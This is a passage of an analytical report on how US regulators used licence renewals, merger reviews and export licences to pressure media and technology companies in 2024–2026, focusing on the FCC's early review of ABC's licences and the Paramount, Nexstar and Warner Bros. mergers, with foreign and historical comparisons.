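Congress ended these contests in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which added 47 U.S.C. 309(k). That section requires the FCC to renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations of the Communications Act or the agency's rules, and has committed no lesser violations that together form a pattern of abuse. The FCC must judge each application "with respect to that station, during the preceding license term", as it acknowledged in a May 2026 notice about the ABC renewals.

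A station that fails the test may still get a renewal with conditions or for a shorter term. The FCC can refuse renewal only after a hearing, and only if no mitigating factor justifies a lighter penalty. It may not consider whether somebody else would run the station better, and it cannot accept other applications for the channel until it has refused the renewal. Under this law, the Florida challengers could not have applied until then.

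However, the 1996 Act kept the public-interest standard, which officials can still use as a pretext. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank that opposed the ABC review, argued that the FCC could not lawfully take away a licence on such a vague basis. The Communications Act also forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts. But courts have had few chances to define the standard's limits, because the FCC rarely refuses to renew a licence.

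The length of the licence also protects owners. An owner whose licence has five years left needs nothing from the FCC, unlike a company waiting for it to approve a merger. This protection depends on the FCC waiting for the licence to expire.

### Carr and the Kimmel suspension

In December 2024, a few weeks before Trump returned to office, Disney agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle his lawsuit against ABC News. NPR reported that many outside lawyers thought Disney would have won. Despite the settlement, Brendan Carr, whom Trump chose as FCC chairman, soon reopened a conservative group's complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC. The CBS complaint alleged "news distortion". When the group first filed it, in October 2024, Carr called the policy against distortion "a very, very narrow rule", according to Lawfare.

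In September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts ABC's late-night comedy show, said in a monologue that Trump's supporters were trying to score political points from the killing and to disown the suspect. Carr called the monologue part of a "concerted effort to lie to the American people", a remark that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press later cited to the FCC. On a podcast that ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) dates to 17 September, Carr told the host, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead".

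ABC suspended the show that evening. Two large owners of ABC-affiliated stations also dropped it. One of them, Nexstar, needed the FCC's approval for a merger. Kimmel returned within a week, after a public outcry that some Republicans joined. Senator Ted Cruz called the attempt at censorship "dangerous as hell".

Before the suspension, Carr had named Kimmel, the action he wanted and the agency that would act if he did not get it. He later denied that the government had caused the suspension and blamed Kimmel's ratings. The affiliates' anger and the public mood after a murder probably influenced ABC, but nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

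### Eight early renewals

Kimmel offended the Trumps again in April 2026 with a joke that called Melania Trump an "expectant widow". On 27 April the president and the first lady called for ABC to fire him (The Washington Times, 2026). The next day the head of the FCC's Video Division directed ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days.

The FCC's three-paragraph *Order* (2026) relies on an old rule that lets the agency call in a renewal application early when it considers this "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". The investigation concerned possible violations of the law, "including the agency's prohibition on unlawful discrimination", but the order describes no particular act of discrimination. Its second purpose is to check whether ABC had met its public-interest obligations "more broadly".

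ABC set out the timing in its complaint:

| Station | City | Licence expires | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTVD | Durham | December 2028 | 2.5 |
| WLS-TV | Chicago | December 2029 | 3.5 |
| KTRK-TV | Houston | August 2030 | 4.2 |
| KABC-TV | Los Angeles | December 2030 | 4.5 |
| KGO-TV | San Francisco | December 2030 | 4.5 |
| KFSN-TV | Fresno | December 2030 | 4.5 |
| WABC-TV | New York | June 2031 | 5.0 |
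| WPVI-TV | Philadelphia | August 2031 | 5.2 |

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and on the ordinary schedule only the Durham licence would expire before then. The order put all eight licences before an FCC with a majority of his nominees and gave ABC an application to worry about, which it had not had before.

Carr has attributed the order to an FCC investigation of Disney's diversity, equity and inclusion policies. In a letter the FCC released, he defended the order by citing "serious allegations" that Disney companies had discriminated by race, gender or other protected characteristics. The FCC prohibits discrimination by broadcasters, and it had been investigating Disney since June 2025, well before the second Kimmel dispute. Carr said in May that the company's answers had been "disingenuous, deficient and improper". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, ABC replied that it had handed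 over thousands of documents and that nobody at the agency had complained before the order came out.

None of this explains why the FCC needed renewal applications, since it could already demand documents and had done so in two letters of inquiry. The New York station, WABC-TV, told the agency that the obvious way to investigate discrimination was through the investigation it had already begun. TechFreedom similarly argued that the FCC could bring an ordinary enforcement case if it had evidence of a violation.

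The FCC had used the early-renewal rule only one day before, against a smaller broadcaster, Bridge News. According to WABC-TV's objection, that was the rule's first use in over fifty years. Officials might have been reviving the rule for reasons unrelated to Kimmel, or they might have wanted a precedent for ABC. The FCC later rejected any link to Kimmel and asked the court to look at events a week before Trump's outburst, according to LateNighter's *FCC Denies Kimmel Retaliation Claim as It Moves to Toss ABC Lawsuit*.

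Former FCC chairs, commissioners and senior staff from both parties also objected. In comments filed by the legal group Protect Democracy (2026) and other lawyers, they called the proceeding unprecedented in the agency's history and said it sent "a chilling message to all broadcasters". Conservative groups petitioned the FCC to refuse the renewals because they considered the network biased. The agency had presented its review as a discrimination inquiry, but the public was soon using it to argue about ABC's news coverage.

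ABC also argued that the early review could lead to a refusal or drag on for years, but could not end in renewal, because the Communications Act bars the FCC from renewing a broadcast licence more than thirty days before it expires. If correct, this argument is damaging to the agency, because it means a company under such a review cannot clear its name by cooperating.

### The address that ABC did not air

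On 16 July 2026 Trump gave a prime-time address, and ABC decided not to broadcast it live. The company has since told the court that it knew Trump wanted live coverage and considered the risk of retaliation. It livestreamed the speech on its digital channel, ABC News Live, which it would not ordinarily have done.

Despite the compromise, Trump said during the speech that the decisions by ABC and NBC not to carry it "should mean a revocation of their licenses". Within a week, Carr said the FCC would consider ABC's choice in the renewal review.

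Carr's statement is hard to reconcile with his account of the review, because a decision not to air a speech has no bearing on whether Disney discriminates in hiring. American stations have no legal duty to carry presidential addresses live, though Carr could answer that renewal covers a station's whole service to the public, and the April order did mention wider obligations. On his reasoning, a network's news judgment on one evening in July could count against eight local stations in an inquiry that supposedly began with employment practices.

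ABC's lawyers gave the court other examples of decisions made under pressure. The network put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, then a Democratic candidate for the Senate, on YouTube instead of television. *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November elections. A company suing for retaliation has a strong incentive to describe its choices this way, and Carr was separately trying to apply equal-time rules to *The View*. Those rules require a station that gives time to one candidate to offer the same to rivals, so cautious lawyers might have recommended the same changes anyway. Still, broadcasters rarely tell a court which programmes they changed out of fear of a regulator.

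### ABC goes to court

Disney, ABC and the eight stations sued the FCC in the federal district court in Washington on 18 August. A few days earlier, Josh D'Amaro, Disney's chief executive since March, had said that the company would not "be told how to run that side of our business". Disney had settled in 2024, but a concession this time would have affected its news and entertainment every night.

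ABC was also in a hurry because Bloomberg had reported that the FCC might act before early September, and the company feared a hearing designation order for all eight stations. The judge, Loren AliKhan, told the agency on the first day to notify her immediately if it issued one. Two days later she added that both sides would then have to appear in court on the next business day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

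Carr called the suit "a meritless case based on their own campaign of disinformation", TV Tech reported in *Carr Calls ABC Suit `Meritless'*. The FCC responded in court on 3 September with its *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026). The government argued that a district judge had no jurisdiction because Congress had reserved challenges to FCC orders for the appeals courts, and that the suit was premature because the agency had not refused anything. Carr summed up both arguments by saying that Disney was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

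These arguments are stronger than the one about Kimmel. If any company could get a judge to halt an investigation by alleging a political motive, regulators would struggle to investigate well-funded companies. Justice Department lawyers warned that stopping the FCC would "seriously harm both the government and the public".

ABC replied that the proceeding itself harmed it. It argued that if it had to wait for a final refusal before suing, it would spend years making editorial decisions under threat, and the FCC might never issue a decision it could appeal. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer compared the company's position to having its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*.

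### The injunction

AliKhan, a Biden nominee, refused to dismiss ABC's case on 25 November and issued a preliminary injunction against the early review. She wrote that this was "not a close case" and found that ABC was likely to prove First Amendment retaliation, meaning a government act that punishes protected speech and would deter an ordinary speaker.

On causation, AliKhan relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Carr. She counted eleven occasions in two years on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions. She described a "call-and-response" between the two men and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". Given these statements, she wrote, it was "no coincidence" that the FCC had begun the renewals one day after Trump's attack on Kimmel (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner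 praises ruling*). She also found that Disney had responded to every query in the diversity investigation, which undercut Carr's complaint about deficient answers.

The one-day gap would have proved little by itself, but it followed repeated demands for the same penalty and a public threat from the chairman. Few officials leave this much evidence, and a chairman who did the same things but said less in public might have won.

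AliKhan then considered whether the review would silence a typical broadcaster. ABC could lose its licences, a penalty she called "existential", so in her view early renewal proceedings created "a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". ABC did not have to wait for a refusal, because a premature review begun in retaliation was already unlawful and its effects would be hard to reverse.

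ABC had also asked the judge to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" by which the FCC might coerce it into changing its editorial choices. She declined because ABC had not specified any future threats apart from the early renewals, according to *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026). A general ban on pressure would be hard to enforce and might have stopped legitimate inquiries. But the refusal leaves Carr free to keep criticising ABC in interviews, and the injunction does not cover the equal-time dispute over *The View*.

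An FCC spokesperson called the decision "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and predicted that the agency would prevail in full. Two days after the ruling, an interviewer on the business channel CNBC asked Carr whether the matter was still about Kimmel. Carr answered that broadcasters, unlike cable channels or newspapers, must serve the public interest and stand "in the shoes of the entire community that they serve". He said many people had ignored that standard over the years, according to Leeman (2026) in *CNBC Reporter Asks Brendan Carr ‘Are We Still Talking About Kimmel?’*. That defence is much broader than the discrimination inquiry he had cited in the spring, and it makes the judge's conclusion about motive easier to believe.

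Carr has said that the commission will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). No filing had become public by the start of December. The injunction is preliminary, so ABC must still win the underlying case even if the injunction survives an appeal.

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, said the ruling proved that the FCC was "a paper tiger" and urged other broadcasters to choose "courage over capitulation". Disney can follow that advice more easily than a family that owns two stations in a small town. Even in Disney's case, seven months passed between the order and the injunction, and an election took place during that time.

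### Three broadcasters that lost their licences

American officials have mostly threatened to refuse licence renewals, while governments elsewhere have refused them, in one case with a state-run replacement ready to take over the channel.

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV), one of Venezuela's oldest private channels, fiercely opposed President Hugo Chávez. When a coup briefly removed him in April 2002, RCTV sided with his opponents and did not broadcast his supporters' protests. Chávez announced in December 2006 that the government would not renew RCTV's licence, and the channel went off the air when it expired on 27 May 2007. A new state channel took over RCTV's frequency and, under a court order, used its transmitters.

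Venezuela's government accused RCTV, a private television channel, of helping the 2002 coup against Hugo Chávez. It could have prosecuted the channel's managers, but it never took the accusation to trial and instead refused to renew RCTV's licence. Venevisión, another private channel, had also opposed Chávez in 2002 but had since softened its coverage. Its licence ran out on the same day as RCTV's, and the government renewed it. RCTV moved to cable, where operators dropped it in January 2010 after it failed to carry Chávez's speeches. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the government's real aim had been to silence a critic and ordered it to restore the licence, but Venezuela did not comply.

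In the Philippines, a broadcaster needs a franchise from Congress. The 25-year franchise of ABS-CBN, the country's largest network, expired on 4 May 2020. President Rodrigo Duterte was angry that the network had not aired some of his 2016 campaign advertisements and had repeatedly vowed to block a renewal. ABS-CBN apologised in February 2020 and Duterte accepted the apology, but Congress still did not act on the renewal bills. The regulator ordered the network off the air the day after the franchise expired.

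A committee of the House of Representatives voted 70 to 11 against a new franchise for ABS-CBN that July. Its members cited complaints about ownership, taxes and labour practices, although officials from the responsible agencies had told senators they knew of no serious violations. Duterte's spokesman said the president was neutral. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and in 2022 the regulator assigned the network's frequencies to a company owned by Manuel Villar, a billionaire ally of Duterte. ABS-CBN survived by making programmes for other channels and the internet.

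Hungary's Media Council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station critical of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, because the station had repeatedly broken reporting rules. For instance, it had been late in filing data on the share of Hungarian music it played. A court upheld the refusal, and Klubrádió went off the air on 14 February 2021 but continued online. The council later rejected its bid for the same frequency because of errors in the application. Hungarian officials said they had simply applied the law.

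The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the court's judges, concluded that Hungary had broken EU law. By then, Klubrádió had been off the FM band for more than four years.

Political control of the decision made these refusals easier. Chávez's government decided RCTV's case directly, Duterte's allies dominated the House, and Orbán's party had used its parliamentary majority to choose every member of the Media Council. The FCC may also be open to political control, since two of its three current commissioners are Trump nominees.

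The legal standards differed more. The Philippine Congress could withhold a franchise without finding any wrongdoing, and Hungary's council could refuse renewal for repeated minor breaches. Under the 1996 Act, the FCC would have to establish that each ABC station had failed the renewal test and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough.

All three broadcasters had to stop broadcasting once their licence or franchise ran out, even if they had a good case and went to court. In the United States, by contrast, if a station has applied for renewal, the Communications Act keeps its licence in force until the FCC reaches a final decision, however long the hearing takes.

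## Merger reviews

Long licence terms protect a broadcaster from political pressure only until it agrees to a merger, because it then needs the FCC's consent within months. Paramount was waiting for that consent when it settled Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview in July 2025, and the FCC approved its sale about three weeks later.

### Antitrust deadlines and the FCC's open-ended review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and one of the two agencies reviews the deal. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agency wants more documents, it issues a "second request", which extends the wait until the companies have handed them over, often months later, and normally for another 30 days after that. The companies may then complete the deal unless a federal judge stops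 them.

The FCC's separate review of licence transfers has no binding deadline. The agency aims to decide within 180 days, but it set that target itself and can pause the clock or miss it.

| | Antitrust agencies | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| To stop a deal, officials must | Sue and convince a federal judge | Withhold consent, or order a hearing |
| Who has to prove the case | The agency | The companies |
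| Question to settle | Would the merger harm competition? | Would it serve the public interest? |
| Binding deadline | Yes, though document requests extend it | None |
| If officials do nothing | The companies may close the deal | The companies must keep waiting |

If the antitrust agencies don't act before the waiting period ends, the companies can merge. This is close to a deemed approval, a rule that treats an application as granted if the agency misses its deadline, except that the antitrust agencies can still sue afterwards, as The Capitol Forum noted when the waiting period ran out on a later Paramount deal. A merger that needs FCC approval, however, can't go ahead until the FCC grants it. An FCC chairman who wants a concession can therefore delay the decision until the companies agree to it, and in the meantime they have nothing to appeal.

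Antitrust officials have some leverage too. A trial can outlast a buyer's financing, so companies often accept conditions to avoid one. But a company that finds the conditions outrageous can refuse them and make the agency prove its case in court. If the FCC stalls a review, the company's main legal remedy is mandamus, a court order that compels an agency to act, which judges rarely grant.

### The *60 Minutes* lawsuit

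Skydance, a film company led by David Ellison, agreed to take over Paramount, the owner of CBS, in July 2024. Much of the money came from his father Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle and a supporter of Trump. That October the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the presidential election, and aired one part of her answer to a question about Israel. Another CBS programme had aired a different part. Trump sued in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the editing had deceived consumers, and demanded $10 billion, which he later raised to $20 billion. CBS said it had shortened a long answer, as broadcasters routinely do.

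A "news distortion" complaint against CBS concerned the same interview. In November 2024, soon after Trump picked him to lead the FCC, Carr said on Fox News that the complaint would probably come up in the review of the Skydance deal. The outgoing chairwoman dismissed the complaint in January 2025. After Carr revived it, CBS gave the FCC the full transcript, and the agency published it.

By spring the FCC was the only regulator that had yet to approve the merger. Its 180-day target for a decision passed in May without one. Bill Owens, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, had already resigned, saying that he could no longer make "independent decisions" about the programme. The head of CBS News left a few weeks later. NickALive! (2025), a television blog, reported both departures and a warning from the correspondent Scott Pelley that a settlement with an apology could be "very damaging"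 to the company's reputation.

Paramount settled on 1 July for $16 million, which covered Trump's legal costs and a contribution to his future presidential library. The company did not apologise but agreed that *60 Minutes* would release transcripts of its interviews with presidential candidates after they aired. Trump later said he also expected about $20 million in advertising and public-service announcements from the new owners, but Paramount said it knew of no such promise.

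Skydance then promised the FCC, in letters dated 22 July, that the new company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and that an ombudsman would take complaints of bias in CBS's news for at least two years. The FCC approved the transfer two days later by two votes to one. Carr said that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that it was "time for a change" (Grantham-Philips, *FCC approves Paramount's $8 billion deal with Skydance, capping months of turmoil*, 2025).

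Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. In a statement released by the FCC (2025), she accused the agency of using its power to pressure Paramount into "a private legal settlement". She also objected to "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions" and to the FCC's intervention in hiring, which she said was a matter for other agencies. She said that Carr had at first planned to let staff approve the deal, and that she had pressed for a public vote because the FCC had "buried the outcome of backroom negotiations" with Verizon and T-Mobile. Shortly before the FCC approved their own acquisitions, both companies had told it that they were ending diversity programmes. Verizon did so the day before its approval.

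Paramount maintained throughout that the lawsuit was "completely separate from, and unrelated to" the Skydance deal. Carr said that the president's suit played no part in his review.

The promises on diversity and the ombudsman are documented beyond dispute, because the FCC relied on them in its order. The dates and Carr's prediction about the complaint are also on record. The link between the $16 million and the approval is an inference. No published letter, message or testimony shows that anyone at the FCC asked for the settlement or held up the application to get it. Part of the delay has an innocent explanation, because two commissioners left in early June and the FCC had too few members to hold a vote for a couple of weeks, though its staff could have acted.

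Even so, the evidence that Paramount settled to protect its merger is fairly strong. Many lawyers thought the suit was weak, the plaintiff had chosen the chairman of the agency whose approval the merger needed, and the settlement was small compared with the value of the deal. A sensible board could have paid without being threatened. The evidence that the FCC used the merger as leverage is weaker because, apart from the chairman's remark on Fox News, the record would look much the same if he had never intended to do so.

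Critics also pointed to CBS's decision to cancel Stephen Colbert's *Late Show*, which it announced three days after Colbert mocked the settlement on air as a bribe. Paramount said the reasons were financial, which is plausible because late-night television was losing viewers and advertisers everywhere. But the timing made people unlikely to believe the company.

After the deal closed in August, Ellison appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, as ombudsman and made Bari Weiss, a prominent critic of the mainstream press, editor-in-chief of CBS News. He may have wanted to take CBS in this direction anyway. If so, he gave up almost nothing by making his promises to the FCC, and viewers cannot tell how much of the change was due to him rather than the regulator.

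### Nexstar and Tegna

Nexstar, the largest owner of American television stations, agreed in August 2025 to buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. The combined company would reach 80% of television households, according to the California Attorney General's Office, but a federal rule capped any one owner at 39%. Nexstar therefore needed the FCC to approve the transfer and to waive or repeal the cap. It still needed both when it dropped Jimmy Kimmel's show that September.

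Trump at first spoke against lifting the cap because he thought it might let the national networks grow. But in February 2026 he publicly called for officials to get the Nexstar deal done, saying it would create competition for the networks he calls fake news. Carr publicly agreed. On 19 March, FCC staff in the Media Bureau approved the transfer and waived the cap. Nexstar promised to sell six stations within two years. The Justice Department did not sue, and Nexstar completed the purchase.

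The president had publicly asked for this approval before the agency granted it, which is better evidence of political influence than exists for most mergers. But Carr had argued for years that local stations needed to be bigger to stand up to the networks and technology companies, so he might well have approved the deal even if the president had never mentioned it.

Opponents had trouble getting a court to review the FCC's decision. The satellite company DirecTV, which pays stations for their programmes, and several cable associations asked the commissioners to overrule their staff, then appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, before the commissioners had ruled. On 9 July the court dismissed the appeals in *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), explaining that nobody can appeal a staff decision until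 the commissioners have ruled on it, and that no statute sets a deadline for that ruling. The judges also refused to order a vote, because a delay of three months was not "egregious". Delay hurts an applicant the agency dislikes, but in this case it protected one the agency favoured. The FCC can approve a merger through its staff, let the companies close it, and keep the approval out of the appeals court until the commissioners vote.

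The obstacle came instead from federal antitrust law, which allows suits by states and by private companies that a merger would injure. Eight state attorneys general and DirecTV sued in California in March, and the states' coalition has since grown to 13, with members from both parties. On 17 April a federal judge ordered Nexstar to run Tegna's stations independently and hold its assets separately until the case ends. The judges in Washington cited that injunction as a reason the opponents did not need their help.

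Nexstar says the suit wastes public money and protects DirecTV (Patton, 2026, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*). On 6 August the California judge found that Nexstar had broken the injunction through its appointments to Tegna's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*).

The FCC voted on the same day, again by two to one, to repeal the 39% cap. Station owners had lobbied for this, arguing that they now compete with YouTube and Amazon as well as with each other, and the argument has some force. But the commissioners replaced the cap with case-by-case review, according to Cobb and Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Votes to Repeal National Broadcast Ownership Cap*. The limit had been fixed, at least on paper. Growing past 39% now depends on the commission's discretion, so every large station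 owner has one more reason to stay on good terms with the chairman.

Despite the support of the president and the FCC, Nexstar has so far merged with Tegna only on paper and still does not control it. A federal appeals court in California heard Nexstar's challenge to the injunction on 17 November, as Jacobson reported in *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (2026), and had not ruled by early December. The trial is due in early July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*.

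### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

After acquiring Paramount, Skydance tried to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. Warner had no broadcast stations, so the FCC had no licence transfers to approve. Officials who wanted to influence the outcome had to use antitrust review.

Warner preferred Netflix as a buyer, and on 5 December 2025 agreed to sell it the studio and streaming businesses for $27.75 a share. Three days later Paramount offered Warner's shareholders $30 a share in cash for the whole company, according to *Paramount Skydance’s $110 Billion Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026), a note by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advised a committee of Paramount's board. The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), an anti-monopoly group, says Warner turned down nine Paramount bids before accepting one.

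That December, Trump said the Netflix deal "could be a problem" because of the companies' combined market share, and that he would be involved in the decision. He also said CNN should be sold. In February he said he would leave the matter to the Justice Department, but later that month he demanded that Netflix remove Susan Rice, a former Democratic official, from its board or "pay the consequences".

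Days later Paramount raised its offer, and Netflix declined to match it. Good Morning America reported that Netflix called the deal "no longer financially attractive" at the new price and collected a $2.8 billion termination fee. Progressive Hub, a left-wing site, pointed out that Netflix's chief executive had been at the White House that same day and asked what he had been told. Nobody has produced evidence that he was told anything relevant, and the high price and the termination fee are probably enough to explain why Netflix withdrew.

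Political favour could have influenced the auction without any threat. Suppose two bidders each offer $30 a share for a company whose shares would be worth $20 without a deal. If shareholders think one bidder has a 90% chance of clearance and the other 70%, the offers are worth $29 and $27 to them. The second bidder would have to offer almost $33 to match the first. Any board comparing bids has to make this kind of judgment, and a president's remarks can change it before an agency begins its review.

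The Justice Department cleared Paramount's purchase on 12 June 2026. It found no threat to competition in film, broadcast television or streaming, according to LAist. It asked for no conditions, Dina reported in *DOJ clears Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026), Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, accused the department of "just picking winners and losers" and pointed to the Ellisons' closeness to Trump. No court could have tested the accusation, because judges do not review a decision not to sue. Antitrust law does little to stop officials from clearing a doubtful merger as a favour, although it makes it hard for them to punish a company whose merger is sound.

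State attorneys general are the main check on political favours in merger reviews. Twelve of them filed an antitrust suit against the Paramount-Warner Bros. merger in July. A judge halted the merger within a week, and the companies then agreed to wait until June 2027 or a ruling, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026). Paramount called the suit political, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta denied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rob Bonta denies antitrust lawsuit against Paramount-Warner Bros. merger is about politics* (2026).

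Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders a fee if the merger closed late, and with a trial running to mid-March it expected to owe them at least $1.2 billion, according to *Paramount Outlines How It Will Pay $1 Billion-Plus in Fees* (Fuster, 2026). On 21 September, Paramount settled with the states. It promised to make more films in the United States, put millions of dollars into a fund for workers who lose their jobs, and accept monitoring of its news operations' editorial independence, according to *States Settle Lawsuit Over Paramount-Warner Merger* (KQED, 2026).

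Skydance (2026), as the combined company now calls itself, told shareholders that it completed the purchase on 6 October. Manfredi reported in *Skydance Sued Again* (2026) that a group of consumers has gone back to court seeking to undo the deal.

The states' settlement deserves the same scrutiny as the FCC's. Film production in the United States has little to do with competition between studios, and California has an obvious interest in it. The monitoring term concerns the news, and Bonta's office had considered making the company sell CNN, according to PYMNTS's *California Weighs CNN Divestiture as Paramount-Warner Merger Faces Antitrust Review* (2026). Monitoring editorial independence is supposed to protect journalists from their owner, while CBS's ombudsman hears complaints against journalists. But an elected Democrat obtained the monitoring and an FCC with a Republican majority obtained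 the ombudsman, each from a company that was losing money or time every week. Bonta did have to persuade a judge to stop the merger before he could bargain, and a trial date limited how long he could delay it. Paramount had neither protection at the FCC in 2025.

### Omnicom and political advertising boycotts

Antitrust agencies can also obtain merger conditions that concern politics, as the FTC did with two advertising companies. Omnicom agreed in December 2024 to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. Both buy advertising space for large companies, and conservatives had long complained that ad agencies kept their clients' money away from right-wing websites and from X, Elon Musk's social network.

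In June 2025 the FTC allowed Omnicom's merger under a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a trial. The order bars Omnicom from steering advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients can still tell Omnicom where to place their own advertisements.

The FTC reasoned that a merger would leave fewer ad agencies, which could then more easily agree to boycott a publisher. Collusion between competitors is a normal antitrust concern, so the condition is more plausibly relevant than a payment to a presidential library. But its scope is odd for an order aimed at collusion, because it singles out political reasons and restricts what Omnicom does alone as well as what it does with others. The order could instead have banned agreements between agencies to boycott anyone for any reason.

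Omnicom could have refused the condition and gone to trial, where the FTC might have struggled to prove its theory. But it had little reason to refuse, because the condition cost it almost no revenue and left its clients free to choose. No judge reviewed the settlement, because the FTC approves its own merger settlements after a public comment period, while the Justice Department's need a federal court's approval. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners three months earlier, so no Democrat took part in the decision.

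### Earlier presidents and earlier conditions

In the winter of 1963–64, Lyndon Johnson traded a merger approval for newspaper support. Two Houston banks wanted to merge, and John T. Jones, the president of the *Houston Chronicle*, had an interest in one of them. Johnson's telephone recordings show him holding back the approval until Jones promised in writing that the paper would support him for as long as he was president. Jones sent the letter, and the banks got their merger. No one has documented such an explicit exchange in the Paramount case, but the public learned of Johnson's only when the recordings came out decades later.

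In 1971, Richard Nixon telephoned the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an appeal in the Justice Department's challenge to acquisitions by ITT, a conglomerate. The department settled that summer, around the time that an ITT subsidiary pledged money towards the Republican convention. Investigators never proved that the pledge bought the settlement. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that requires a judge to review the Justice Department's antitrust settlements.

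The best comparison is a merger review from Trump's first term, because it involved the same president and the same news channel. AT&T agreed in October 2016 to buy Time Warner, which then owned CNN. Trump promised during the campaign to block the deal. The companies structured it so that no FCC licences would change hands, and Time Warner sold its only broadcast station, in Atlanta. That left the merger to be reviewed by the Justice Department, which sued to stop it in November 2017.

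AT&T suspected that Trump's anger at CNN lay behind the suit and asked for the government's communications with the White House. The judge, Richard Leon, refused. In June 2018 he ruled that the government had not proved its case, which did not require him to decide why it had sued. AT&T closed the deal that week without selling CNN or accepting any condition from the court. An appeals court upheld the decision in February 2019. *The New Yorker* later reported that Trump had told an aide to make sure the suit went ahead, but the head of the antitrust division denied receiving any such instruction.

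The merger took 20 months from agreement to closing, and few companies could have afforded the fight. Still, AT&T won despite the president's public opposition because the government had the burden of proof. In an FCC review, AT&T would have had to show that the merger served the public interest, and the agency would have had no deadline for deciding.

The FCC also attached unrelated conditions to mergers long before Carr. When AT&T bought BellSouth in 2006, under George W. Bush, it promised to bring 3,000 outsourced jobs back to the United States. When Comcast took over NBCUniversal in 2011, under Barack Obama, it promised cheap internet access for poor families and 1,000 extra hours of local news a year. It also promised to keep NBC's news ombudsman, which set a precedent for the ombudsman in the Paramount deal. Comcast's ombudsman, however, was meant to protect journalists from interference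 by the new owners, and the FCC did not suggest that NBC's coverage was politically biased.

Democratic officials have also used delay. Standard General, an investment firm, agreed in 2022 to buy Tegna, which Nexstar bought four years later. In February 2023, under President Biden, FCC staff sent the application to a hearing to examine whether the deal would cut newsroom jobs and raise cable bills. The buyer's financing expired in May, before any hearing could finish, and the sale collapsed. Republicans accused the agency of killing the deal without having to reject it. That accusation had some merit, whether or not the concerns about jobs and prices were valid.

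Regulators under presidents of both parties have long extracted concessions from merging companies, and presidents of both parties have long taken an interest in who owns the news. The Paramount case is unusual because the president was personally a party to the lawsuit the company settled, and because the regulator treated the slant of a network's news as something a merger should correct. The relationship between the White House and the FCC has also changed. In 2018 Sinclair, a broadcaster friendly to Trump, wanted to buy Tribune's stations. Ajit Pai, Trump's own choice as FCC chairman, doubted that Sinclair had been candid about its plans to sell some stations, and all the commissioners voted to send the deal to a hearing. The deal collapsed within weeks. Trump complained that the decision was unfair, and Pai stood by it.

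## Export licences

Courts blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licences and delayed Nexstar's merger. Companies that export sensitive technology can expect much less help from the courts, because Congress exempted export control from most of the procedures that other agencies must follow. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used its power over export licences to seek a share of what Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earns in China.

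### What counts as an export

Most American exports need no licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of them, and each item's classification number determines which destinations require a licence. A powerful AI chip might be exported to Britain without a licence but need one for China. BIS can also restrict unlisted items based on who will use them, such as a foreign military intelligence agency.

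An exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. If they disagree, the application goes up through a series of committees and can reach the president. The Act requires prompt decisions and reasons for refusals, but the 30-day target in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* is a nonbinding "sense of Congress".

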